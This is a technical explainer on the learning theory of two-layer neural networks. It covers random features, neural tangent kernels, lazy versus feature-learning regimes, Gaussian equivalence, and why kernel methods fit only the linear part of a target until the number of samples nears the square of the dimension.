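# Why gradient descent on two-layer networks learns linear features first, and how well random-feature and kernel models describe it

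## The network, the data and the linear part of a target

A two-layer neural network is the smallest kind of neural network that can fit curves. It computes many weighted sums of its input numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum and adds up the results. With enough of these units, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Yet in many of the settings that theorists can analyse exactly, it predicts no better than ordinary linear regression. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) describes this for a network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. The network can represent nonlinear functions, but it learns only the linear component of the function behind the data. Something similar happens when all the weights are trained. Kalimeris and colleagues observed in 2019 that neural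 networks first fit the best linear classifier and only later fit more complex functions. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) cites this finding alongside its own theorems.

This does not hold for neural networks in general. With a different input distribution, number of samples or training step size, the same network may fit curves.

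In symbols, the network is

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + a_2 σ(w_2·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x).

The input x is a vector of d numbers, and the network has N hidden neurons, where N is called the width. Each neuron has its own weight vector w_i, and the first layer computes the N projections w_i·x. The network then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to each projection. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The second layer multiplies each result by a coefficient a_i and adds up the products.

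The first layer sets the directions in input space along which the network can bend, and the second layer sets how much each bend contributes. If the first layer stays at its random starting values, the network is called a random features model, and fitting the second layer is linear regression on N fixed features. The model's output can still be a nonlinear function of x, because the features are nonlinear, but training can't change the directions.

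### Gaussian inputs and hidden directions

Most of the theory uses artificial data. The coordinates of x are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is y = f*(x) plus some noise, where f* is the target function. The inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so only the labels carry information about which directions matter. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, describe a trade-off in which a strong assumption about the inputs allows great freedom in the choice of target. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, loosen that assumption and extend this kind of analysis to classification. Their inputs need not have mean zero or be Gaussian, as long as their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

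The simplest interesting target depends on the input through one hidden direction:

f*(x) = g(u·x),

where u is a vector of length 1 and g, the link function, is a curve on the real line. This is a single-index target. A multi-index target depends on a few projections instead of one. Statisticians studied both for decades before learning theorists took them up as test cases for feature learning, which in this setting means finding u (or the few directions) from data.

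Dandi and colleagues use the multi-index example f*(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the first two coordinates. Both terms have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so a model that captures only the linear term x_1 misses half the variance. In their 2023 simulations, with d = 256 and between 4d and 16d samples, random features did no better than a linear fit of this kind.

Training minimises the squared loss, the average of (f(x) − y)² over n training samples. The goal is a low test error, the expected squared gap on a new input, which papers define in two ways. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) measures the gap to f* itself, so a perfect predictor scores zero. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) measures the gap to the noisy label, then subtracts the part that no predictor can remove and calls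 the result the excess risk. The two quantities are equal when the noise averages to zero. The figures below use the first definition.

### Hermite polynomials

Because u has length 1, the projection z = u·x is itself a standard Gaussian variable. The natural way to take apart a function of z is a family of polynomials that suits the Gaussian. The first three Hermite polynomials are

H_1(z) = z, H_2(z) = z² − 1, H_3(z) = z³ − 3z,

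and H_0 is the constant 1. The subtracted terms are there to make different members of the family uncorrelated. Plain z³ and z are strongly correlated under a Gaussian, since the average of z⁴ is 3. Taking away 3z brings the average of z·(z³ − 3z) to 3 − 3 = 0. The same holds for every pair of different degrees, and the average of H_k(z)² is k! (so 1, 2 and 6 for the first three).

Any function with finite variance under the Gaussian is a sum of these polynomials with suitable weights. The weight on the k-th is the Hermite coefficient,

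c_k = E[σ(z) H_k(z)] / k!,

where E is the average over z. The symbol c_k belongs to the activation σ, and c*_k is the same quantity for the link function g of the target. Since the pieces are uncorrelated, their variances add up with no cross terms, and degree k contributes k!·c_k². Some authors divide H_k by √k! first, which changes the coefficients but not these variances.

Take a neuron whose weight vector w has length 1, and let m = w·u be its overlap with the hidden direction u. For Gaussian inputs x, H_j(w·x) and H_k(u·x) are uncorrelated when j ≠ k and have correlation m^k when j = k. In high dimension d, a random direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with u. With d = 10,000 that is 0.01, so a randomly placed neuron has a correlation of about 0.01 with the linear piece of the target, 0.0001 with the quadratic piece and 0.000001 with the cubic piece. These differences in correlation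 account for much of the head start of linear features.

### The linear part, the nonlinear part and the error floor

The linear part of a target is its best approximation by a constant plus a linear function of x, and the nonlinear part is whatever remains. For a single-index target with Gaussian inputs the Hermite expansion gives both at once:

f*(x) = [c*_0 + c*_1 (u·x)] + [c*_2 H_2(u·x) + c*_3 H_3(u·x) + …].

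The first bracket is the linear part. By Stein's lemma, its slope c*_1 is the average slope of g under the Gaussian. For g(z) = z², the slopes on the left and right cancel, so the linear part is only a constant. Bruna and Hsu also give the less obvious example g(z) = z³ − 3z. It rises steeply at both ends but falls in the middle, where most of the Gaussian's mass lies, and its average slope is exactly zero.

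Now take any linear predictor b + v·x. Its test error splits into three pieces:

E[(f*(x) − b − v·x)²] = (c*_0 − b)² + ‖c*_1 u − v‖² + E[(nonlinear part)²].

The cross terms vanish because the nonlinear part is uncorrelated with constants and with every linear function of x. The right choice of b and v makes the first two pieces zero. The third piece, the variance of the nonlinear part, contains neither b nor v, so it is the minimum error of any linear predictor. Ba and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for Gaussian inputs, a single-index target and n and N proportional to d, the same lower bound holds for ridge regression on random features and for a broad family of kernel predictors, which are built from fixed similarity scores between inputs.

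### A worked example: the ReLU as target

Let the target be a single ReLU along the hidden direction, f*(x) = max(u·x, 0). One neuron with w = u and a = 1 reproduces it exactly.

The average of max(z, 0) is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and the average of its square is 1/2, half the average of z². Its variance is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) lists closed formulas for the remaining coefficients in an appendix. The first coefficient is 1/2, all higher odd ones are zero, and the even ones shrink steadily in absolute value.

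| Piece of the ReLU | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, z/2 | 0.250 | 73% |
| Quadratic, 0.199 (z² − 1) | 0.080 | 23% |
| Degree 4 | 0.007 | 2% |
| Degree 6 and above | 0.005 | 1% |

The best linear predictor is 0.399 + z/2. Its test error is the sum of the last three rows, about 0.091. Adding a quadratic term would reduce the error to about 0.011.

Since max(z, 0) equals z/2 + |z|/2, the nonlinear part is |z|/2 − 0.399, a V shape shifted down so that it averages to zero. The line gives 0.40 at z = 0, where the true value is 0, and is 0.60 too low at z = 2. Below z = −0.8, where about a fifth of all inputs lie, it predicts negative values for a function that is never negative. It still explains 73% of the variance, so a network could explain that much of a ReLU target without having learned anything about the bend.

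The V is also a harder kind of target than the ReLU it came from, because it has a higher information exponent. This is the degree of the first nonzero Hermite coefficient after the constant, which is 2 for the V and 1 for the ReLU. The examples in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) include z and the ReLU with exponent 1, |z| and z² with exponent 2, and z²·exp(−z²) with exponent 4.

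Applying the same expansion to the ReLU activation gives each neuron's output as a constant, plus half its projection w_i·x, plus a curved remainder. Many theorems remove the constant by using the shifted ReLU max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π), and require c_1 to be nonzero so that every neuron passes on some linear signal. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, and Yoo and colleagues (2026) make both assumptions.

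### The proportional limit

Theorists cannot derive exact formulas for the test error at fixed sizes, so they study the proportional limit, in which the input dimension d, the number of samples n and the width N all go to infinity while the ratios n/d and N/d approach constants. In this limit, random matrix theory gives the test error itself, while other methods give only a bound. Theorists also check the formulas with simulations at ordinary sizes. Moniri and colleagues, for example, used d = 300, N = 500 and n = 1,000.

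The simplest estimate of the hidden direction u is the average of y_i x_i over the samples. Bruna and Hsu show that when c*_1 is nonzero, this average points along u in expectation, with a relative squared error of about d/n. The estimate is therefore mostly noise when n is much smaller than d and nearly exact when n is much larger. A statistical reason for taking n proportional to d is that it puts the problem between these two cases.

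The width is also a compromise. Moniri and Hassani place the proportional limit between two extremes. If N is far larger than d and n, the standard analysis puts the network in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little that the network acts like a kernel method. If N is far smaller than d, the features do change, but the network no longer resembles the overparameterised ones people train in practice.

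Because of this limit, the theorems apply to n = 5d or n = 50d, but not to n = d². For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072 and d² is about 9.4 million.

### Step sizes and their conventions

The last quantity is η, the step size of gradient descent. Papers scale the network and its gradient differently, so the same update to the weights can correspond to very different values of η. The letter for the width also varies. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) write m in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, and Dandi and colleagues write p.

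Ba and colleagues put a factor 1/√N in front of the network and multiply the gradient by √N to compensate. They single out two step sizes. A small step, η = Θ(1) (η stays of constant order as the problem grows), changes the first-layer weight matrix by an amount comparable to its largest singular value, though each weight barely moves relative to its starting value. A large step, η = Θ(√N), moves the weights of a typical neuron by an amount comparable to their starting length. Lobo and colleagues keep the factor in front of the network but don't rescale the gradient, so their η is larger by a factor of order √N for the same update.

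| Source | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | Θ(1) | Θ(√N) |
| Moniri and Hassani | N^α with α = 0 | N^α with α close to 1/2 |
| Lobo and colleagues | Θ(√d) | Θ(d) |
| Dandi and colleagues | not studied | Θ(N) |

Since d and N grow together, each column describes steps of about the same real size. Values of η below use Ba and colleagues' scaling unless the sentence gives another.

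In this literature, "learning linear features" can mean either that the network's output is linear in the input, apart from noise, or that the first-layer weights turn toward u, the direction of the target's linear part. Ba and colleagues found both after a small first gradient step. But the weights can turn toward u without the output becoming linear, because a neuron that points along u still applies a nonlinear activation to the input's projection onto u.

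## When the first layer moves and when it stays near its starting point

Before the first-layer weights can turn toward u they have to move, and how far they move depends on a factor that looks like bookkeeping. Put a prefactor α in front of the network,

f(x) = α [a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x)],

and let every a_i and every projection w_i·x have order one at the start. With α = 1/√N, a wide network ends up in the lazy regime and acts like a kernel method. With α = 1/N, and a step size to match, it ends up in the feature-learning regime, where the hidden layer changes substantially in response to the labels. Both statements are about large N at fixed d, fixed n and a fixed number of training steps, which is a different limit from the proportional one.

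### How far each neuron has to move

Suppose training must change the output at some input x by an amount of order one. Each neuron shifts its projection w_i·x by a small amount δ, upward if a_i is positive and downward if a_i is negative (for an increasing activation), so all the contributions change the output in the same direction. Gradient descent coordinates the shifts this way because the gradient for w_i contains the factor a_i. The output changes by about α·N·δ.

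For α = 1/√N, the output changes by √N·δ, so a shift of δ = 1/√N per neuron is enough to change it by order one. For α = 1/N, the output changes by δ, so every neuron has to move by order one. With 10,000 neurons, the required shift is about 0.01 in the first case and about 1 in the second.

At the start of training, the a_i have random signs, so most of the sum in the output cancels and its N terms add up to about √N rather than N. With α = 1/√N, the starting output is therefore of order one, and tiny coordinated shifts can still change it a lot.

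The same counting shows when a linear approximation in the weights is accurate. Second-order terms add about α·N·δ² to the output. In the lazy case this is about 1/√N, which vanishes as the network widens. When the first layer moves substantially, it is of order one, as large as the first-order change.

The step size η must be matched to α, because the gradient for w_i is proportional to α. With α = 1/√N, a step size of order one moves each neuron by 1/√N, as required. With α = 1/N, the same step size would move each neuron by only 1/N and leave the output almost unchanged, so η must grow in proportion to N. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, carry out this calculation for a network with a single scalar input and one training example per step. After any fixed number of steps, the hidden activations have changed by about 1/√N when α = 1/√N, and by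 order one when α = 1/N and η is proportional to N. These two sizes of movement correspond to Ba and colleagues' small and large steps.

### The linearised network and its two parts

When the weights barely move, the network is close to its first-order expansion around the starting weights a_i⁰ and w_i⁰:

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + α Σ (a_i − a_i⁰) σ(w_i⁰·x) + α Σ a_i⁰ σ′(w_i⁰·x) (w_i − w_i⁰)·x.

Here f_0 is the random function the network computes before training. The sum containing a_i − a_i⁰ is the random features model, which has N trainable coefficients on fixed features. The sum containing w_i − w_i⁰ is the neural-tangent part, which has N·d trainable parameters. For the ReLU, σ′ is 1 on one side of a boundary in input space and 0 on the other. The tangent part can therefore change the function's slope on the side of each neuron's boundary where σ′ is 1, but the boundaries stay at their random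 initial positions.

The expansion is linear in the weights but generally not in x, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach point out in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). A lazy network can therefore fit nonlinear functions of x in principle, and the restriction to linear targets that Ba and colleagues proved comes from having too few samples relative to d.

Training the linearised network is a kernel method. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, gives the short derivation. If the weights follow the negative gradient of the loss continuously, the chain rule gives the rate of change of the prediction at any input x (for the squared loss, up to a factor of 2):

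df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j Θ(x, x_j) (f(x_j) − y_j),

where Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to all the weights. Each training error changes the prediction at x in proportion to the similarity Θ between x and that training input. This holds for any differentiable network at any moment. It describes a kernel method only if Θ stays the same throughout training, and the fixed Θ is then the neural tangent kernel.

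For a two-layer network with α = 1/√N, the kernel splits in the same way as the expansion:

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ σ(w_i·x) σ(w_i·x′) + (x·x′) (1/N) Σ a_i² σ′(w_i·x) σ′(w_i·x′).

As N grows, both sums approach averages over the random starting weights, so the kernel no longer depends on the particular draw. For the ReLU, Chizat and colleagues give these averages as functions of the angle φ between the two inputs. At fixed input lengths, the random-features part is proportional to (π − φ) cos φ + sin φ, and the tangent part to (π − φ) cos φ. For perpendicular inputs, the tangent part is zero and the random-features part is about a third of its maximum.

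### The papers of 2018

Both theories date from 2018. In April, *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen) studied the 1/N scaling, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, and Chizat and Bach published related analyses within months. With α = 1/N the output is an average over neurons, which is why the theory is called "mean field". As N grows, each neuron matters less, and the density of neurons over the possible values of (a, w) describes the whole network. Training moves this density according to a partial differential equation, much as a fluid flows in a potential. The neurons move substantially in this description, so no fixed kernel summarises the result, and the equation is much harder to solve than a linear regression.

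In June 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), it shows that as all the layers widen, the kernel converges to a fixed one and stays fixed during training up to a bounded time. Other researchers used this idea to prove that gradient descent drives the training loss of very wide networks to zero.

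Those proofs made width look like the cause of the kernel behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach argued in December that the cause is scale. They compared two relative changes after one small gradient step: how much the loss falls, and how much the derivative of the output with respect to the weights changes. Training is lazy when the loss falls a lot before the derivative has changed noticeably. For the squared loss this holds when

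κ = ‖f_0 − f*‖ · ‖D²f_0‖ / ‖Df_0‖²

is far below 1, where Df_0 and D²f_0 are the first and second derivatives of the network's output in its weights at the start. Multiplying the output by a constant multiplies the numerator's D² term by that constant and the denominator by its square. As long as the starting error stays bounded, a larger output scale always makes κ smaller. This applies to almost any differentiable model, neural or not.

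For a two-layer network, Chizat and colleagues bound the average κ by a constant times 1/√N + 1/(N·α). Both terms vanish as the network widens if α = 1/√N, but the second stays at 1 if α = 1/N. Values in between, such as α = N^(−3/4), still give lazy training in the limit, but the network approaches it more slowly. The bound assumes a smooth activation and independent starting neurons whose contributions average to zero. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so the weights may stay near their starting point even when κ is large.

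### The largest stable change

With α = 1/√N, taking steps large enough to move each neuron by order one changes the output by α·N = √N, which grows without limit as the network widens. Yang and Hu extended this observation to a classification of scalings in which the size of each layer's weights, a multiplier for each layer and the step size all vary as powers of N. They keep the scalings that are stable, meaning that neither the hidden activations nor the output diverge with N, and in which training changes the output. In the infinite-width limit, training under any of these scalings either changes the hidden features by order one or follows a fixed kernel exactly, but never both.

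The default scaling in software such as PyTorch falls on the kernel side. It has no prefactor, and the second-layer weights a_i start at size 1/√N. In a two-layer network, a step of size η changes each a_i by about η and the output by about N·η, so η must shrink to order 1/N. The first layer's gradient is smaller by a further factor of 1/√N, so its weights move by only about N^(−3/2), which is too little to affect the output even when the changes from all N neurons add up. The default two-layer network is therefore a random features model in the limit of large N. Yang and Hu also tested the limit on the step size by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 images, and found that the largest usable step size fell like 1/N under the default scaling.

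Their alternative, the maximal update parametrization, divides the output by an extra √N and rescales the first layer so that every layer's update contributes an order-one change and nothing diverges. They prove that it is the only stable scaling in their family with this property. For a network with one hidden layer, it is the same as the mean-field scaling. On CIFAR-10, its largest usable step size did not depend on the width.

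How far the weights move depends more on how little the output responds when one neuron moves than on how small the output is at the start. In every stable feature-learning scaling, the starting output tends to zero as N grows, and Petrini argues that the weights must therefore change a lot to fit a target of order one. But a small starting output can't be the whole cause, because Chizat and colleagues get a starting output of exactly zero in lazy networks by pairing each neuron with a copy of opposite sign.

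The theorem covers only networks that use tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU and train for a number of steps that does not grow with N. Yang and Hu mention a toy model by other researchers in which a large step size takes the network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with log N. The theorem does not rule out this behavior, or feature learning in a default network of ordinary finite width.

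### Width alone does not decide the regime

Scaling the starting weights can change the regime at fixed width. Chizat and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with labels from a network of three neurons. Multiplying all the starting weights of such a network by λ multiplies its output by λ², so larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger output scale. As the starting weights grew, the test loss rose and then levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. In another experiment, they varied the width N. Networks with prefactor 1/√N generalised poorly as N grew, while the test error of those with prefactor 1/N stayed close to zero.

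Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, extended this to networks with three hidden layers and real images. They trained the networks to sort Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures into two classes, varying the width N and an extra output scale s separately, with s ranging over 11 orders of magnitude. Their network already contains the factor 1/√N, so s = 1 is the tangent-kernel scaling and s = 1/√N is the mean-field one. After a linear rescaling, the test-error curves for different widths coincided when plotted against s·√N, so the crossover between the regimes occurs at s of order 1/√N. Widening the network while keeping s·√N fixed didn't move it from one regime to the other. Above s·√N of about 1,000, the test error matched that of a kernel frozen at its starting value. Which regime predicted better on images depended on the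 architecture.

The balance between the two layers' starting weights also affects how far the first layer moves. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution for the training of two-layer linear networks when the input coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights satisfy a balance condition. The simplest case has one input number and one hidden neuron, f(x) = a·w·x, with target y = x. Its tangent kernel is (a² + w²)·x·x′. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps λ = a² − w² constant. Since (a² + w²)² = λ² + 4(aw)² and training ends at aw = 1, the kernel's coefficient a² + w² ends at √(λ² + 4).

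| Starting a, w | Kernel size a² + w² at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 100 | 100.02 |
| 0.1, 0 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| 7.07, 7.07 | 100 | 2.00 |

A single-neuron network can thus be lazy or not. Going from a = 10 to a = 0.1 changes only the scale of the starting weights. The rows with a = 10 and a = 7.07 have the same total size, but at a = 10 it is all in the second layer, while at a = 7.07 the two layers share it equally.

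### Two meanings of feature learning

In the table, feature learning means that the tangent kernel changes. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) uses this as its working definition and adds that it is at least a necessary condition. Yang and Hu instead ask whether the hidden activations change by order one. They prove that, for their stable scalings, the activations change by order one exactly when the inner products between them do. This needs proof because activations could in principle change without changing their inner products, for instance if all the weight vectors rotated together.

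A stricter definition requires the kernel to change toward the task. For a single-index target, this means the kernel becomes more sensitive to differences along u than in other directions. A kernel can change without meeting this stricter definition. For example, doubling every weight vector of a ReLU network multiplies the random-features part of the kernel by four, but a predictor that uses only this part favours the same functions as before. Researchers often use the kernel alignment, yᵀKy / (‖K‖·‖y‖²), where K holds the kernel values between training inputs and ‖K‖ is the root of the sum of their squares. Such rescaling does not change the alignment, which rises when inputs with similar labels become more similar under the kernel.

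Even when the labels drive the change in the kernel, the change may improve learning little. Bordelon and colleagues analyse a linear two-layer model built on the features of the starting kernel. A number β measures how easy the target is for that kernel, and the target lies outside the kernel's function space when β is below 1. With ample width and data, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−β) in the lazy regime. With feature learning and β below 1, it falls as t^(−2β/(1 + β)). For β = 0.5, training 100 times longer cuts the loss by a factor of 10 in the lazy regime and about 22 with feature learning. For β above 1, the exponent is the same in both regimes, although the kernel still changes with feature learning. A changing kernel is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something a kernel method could not.

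### Convergence without a fixed kernel

Convergence is easy to prove when the kernel is fixed, and theorists have had trouble proving it without that assumption. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves convergence for a broad family of networks, including some transformers, without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. The proof relies on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent-kernel matrix, computed on the training inputs at the current weights, which controls how much the loss falls at each step. Kernel-regime proofs keep this eigenvalue close to its starting value, while Wang only needs it to stay positive. It may shrink during training, which slows convergence. The admissible step size depends on the depth and on the smaller dimensions of the weight matrices, so it need not shrink as 1/N.

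The assumptions are still substantial. The activations must be analytic, which allows tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) but excludes the ReLU itself. Training must use the full dataset at every step, with a fixed step size. A local condition also limits how strongly the gradient step can point away from a reference stationary point, where the gradient is zero. In Wang's main examples, where the outputs have the same dimension as the inputs, one hidden layer needs more than n·d neurons. For d = 300 and n = 1,000 this is over 300,000 neurons, though Wang notes that the bound may not be sharp. Networks in the proportional limit, where N grows only like d, are far narrower than this.

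The theorem guarantees that training gets close to a stationary point. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a measure-zero set of weights fits the training data perfectly, but gradient descent could still approach a point inside that set. These results concern only the training loss and don't determine whether the weights turn toward u or how well the network predicts on new inputs. Most of the exact results on those two questions still come from two-layer networks and infinite-width limits.

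## Why random features and kernels fit only the linear part until samples approach the square of the dimension

When n and N are proportional to d, a lazy network fits only a linear function, although it can in principle fit nonlinear ones. Two independent random vectors in high dimension are almost perpendicular, so their normalised inner product is close to zero, where a smooth function is almost linear.

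### Linearising the kernel matrix

Suppose the kernel has the form K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d) for some smooth function h. For inputs of length √d, both parts of the infinitely wide network's tangent kernel have this form, up to scaling. If x and x′ are independent Gaussian inputs, x·x′/d has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, while x·x/d is close to 1. With d = 10,000, the n × n kernel matrix of the training inputs therefore has off-diagonal entries of about h(±0.01) and diagonal entries of about h(1).

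Off the diagonal, h(t) = h(0) + h′(0)t + h″(0)t²/2 + …, and the terms differ in the largest eigenvalue they contribute to the matrix. When n is proportional to d, the linear term has entries of size 1/√d and a largest eigenvalue of order one. The quadratic term has entries of size 1/d, all of one sign. Their average is a constant matrix that adds to h(0). The remainder fluctuates around zero, so its eigenvalues are about √n times the size of an entry, or √n/d, which vanishes as d grows. The cubic term is smaller still.

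El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, made this rigorous. For inputs with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the theorem gives

K ≈ [h(0) + h″(0)/(2d)]·11ᵀ + h′(0)·XXᵀ/d + [h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)]·I,

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones, XXᵀ/d holds the normalised inner products of the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue of the difference between the two sides, in absolute value, goes to zero. Matching eigenvalues therefore agree in the limit, as do the eigenvectors of any eigenvalue that stands apart from the rest.

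The inputs can be any linear mixture of independent coordinates with slightly more than four finite moments, not only Gaussian, provided that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay bounded. The proof also needs n proportional to d and an h that is smooth near 0 and near the average variance. The quadratic term is the hardest to handle because the sum of its squared fluctuations does not vanish, so El Karoui had to bound the trace of the fourth power of the matrix to show that no single eigenvalue stays large. Kernels that depend on the distance between inputs, such as the Gaussian kernel, show the same linear behaviour.

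For a random features model with activation σ and infinite width, the Hermite coefficients give h directly:

h(t) = c_0² + c_1² t + 2c_2² t² + 6c_3² t³ + …

The added diagonal term s² = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0) is then the sum of all the terms from degree 2 upward, which is the variance of the activation's nonlinear part. For the ReLU, h(0) = 0.159, h′(0) = 0.25 and h(1) = 0.5, so s² = 0.091. This is the same variance that was left over after fitting a line to the ReLU target, and here it acts as an extra ridge penalty.

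Kernel ridge regression predicts with f̂(x) = Σ a_j h(x·x_j/d), where a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, K is the kernel matrix and λ is the ridge penalty. A new input is almost perpendicular to every training input, so each h is close to its linear approximation and the prediction is close to b + v·x. The kernel's nonlinear terms matter only on the diagonal of K, where they raise the effective penalty from λ to λ + s².

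The leading correction is the sum over j of a_j h″(0)(x·x_j/d)²/2. If the labels contain a term proportional to H_2(u·x), so do the coefficients a_j, and the sum then includes a multiple of (n/d²)·(u·x)². The factor n/d² is 0.05 when d = 100 and n = 500. It reaches order one only when n is of order d², so fitting the quadratic part takes about d² samples.

### Random features as linear features plus noise

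For finite N, the same restriction appears in the correlations between neurons. Each neuron's output is the sum of a constant, a linear part c_1(w_i·x) and a nonlinear part c_2H_2(w_i·x) + c_3H_3(w_i·x) + …. The correlation between the k-th Hermite parts of two random neurons is about d^(−k/2), as it is between a neuron and the hidden direction.

Many small correlations can add up, so the whole covariance matrix of the N features matters. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, write it as a sum over degrees. In the notation used here it is

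c_1² WWᵀ + 2c_2² (WWᵀ)^(2) + 6c_3² (WWᵀ)^(3) + …,

where W has the weight vectors as its rows and (k) means raising each entry to the k-th power. When N is proportional to d, every term from degree 2 upward is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The only exception is the small positive average of the squared overlaps, which merges with the constant. The nonlinear parts of different neurons are then collectively uncorrelated, as independent noise would be. The linear parts are not, because they are all functions of the same d coordinates.

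Gaussian equivalence is the result that one may replace each feature by

σ(w_i·x) → c_0 + c_1(w_i·x) + s·g_i,

with independent standard Gaussian variables g_1, …, g_N for each input, without changing the training or test error in the proportional limit. For the ReLU this is 0.399 + 0.5(w_i·x) + 0.301·g_i. The network itself contains no such noise. Its nonlinear parts are fixed functions of x, but their correlations with one another and with the target are too weak for the second layer to use.

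The same treatment applies to the target, so its nonlinear part becomes label noise. This noise increases the error in two ways, because the learner can't predict it and it also disturbs the estimate of the linear part. For example, suppose ordinary least squares on the raw inputs fits a ReLU target with nonlinear variance 0.091, using n = 5d noiseless samples. The unpredictable part sets an error floor of 0.091, and the disturbance adds 0.091·d/(n − d), or about 0.023.

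The kernel and random-features arguments lead to the same linear model. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) checks this for dot-product kernels, which are infinite-width limits of random features models.

### Who proved the equivalence, and under what conditions

The formula came from random matrix theory. As *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (2026) recounts, Pennington and Worah found the limiting eigenvalue distribution of a nonlinear feature matrix in 2017. Péché showed in 2019 that a linear feature matrix plus independent Gaussian noise has the same limiting distribution. Mei and Montanari then derived the full test error of random-features ridge regression under squared loss.

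Hu and Lu (2020) proved the Gaussian equivalence conjecture for convex losses with a ridge penalty in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*. They replaced the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one sample at a time, and bounded how much each replacement could change the trained model. The bound relies on a central limit theorem, which implies that a weighted sum of many weakly correlated features, such as the trained model's output, is nearly Gaussian.

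Their theorem assumes that n, N and d are proportional and that the labels depend on the input through a linear projection, possibly followed by a nonlinear function and noise. The first-layer weights must be random and independent of the data, so a layer trained for even one gradient step needs a separate proof. *Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices* (2026) has since proved a stronger form, which approximates the resolvent (the matrix inverse in the ridge-regression solution) by a deterministic matrix that depends only on the means and covariances of the features.

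### Fitting one degree at a time

The proportional limit cannot show what happens at n = d² or N = d³. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked this out for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere of radius √d, which Gaussian inputs nearly resemble. They took one resource to be infinite and let the other grow as a power of d:

- With unlimited samples and N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), random features fit the best polynomial of degree ℓ and nothing beyond it.
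- With unlimited samples and the same N, the tangent part of the linearised network fits degree ℓ + 1.
- With unlimited width and n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), no kernel method with a rotation-invariant kernel does better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ, and kernel ridge regression does equally well.

A rotation-invariant kernel keeps the same value when both inputs rotate together. The theorems require N and n to stay a small power of d away from the boundaries, and they hold for each individual target, not only for the worst one. The table applies the theorems to the ReLU target of length 1, using the variances of its Hermite pieces.

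| Samples n (or random features N) | Highest degree fitted | Monomials of that degree at d = 100 | Error left on the ReLU target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below d | 0 | 1 | 0.341 |
| d to d² | 1 | 100 | 0.091 |
| d² to d³ | 2 | 5,050 | 0.011 |
| d³ to d⁴ | 3 | 171,700 | 0.011 |
| d⁴ to d⁵ | 4 | 4,421,275 | 0.005 |

The ReLU has no cubic part, so the error does not fall at d³. Gradient descent on a single neuron learns such a target with far less data. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a result, proved under technical conditions on the activation, that the error is of order (d log d)/n once n exceeds a constant times d log d.

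### Counting monomials

The thresholds follow the number of monomials. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions h(x·x_1/d), …, h(x·x_n/d), so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. Suppose there are B possible targets, uncorrelated with one another and each with variance 1. Any such space captures at most n of their total variance of B. Averaged over the targets, the predictor therefore can't capture at least a fraction 1 − n/B of the variance, whatever the labels and however the method picks its coefficients.

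*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) proves that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)B samples to guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε on every one of the B targets. For products of two coordinates chosen from 100, each +1 or −1, B is 4,950, so an error of 0.1 takes at least 4,455 samples. Non-kernel algorithms that can choose which inputs are labeled need a number of samples that grows only with log d.

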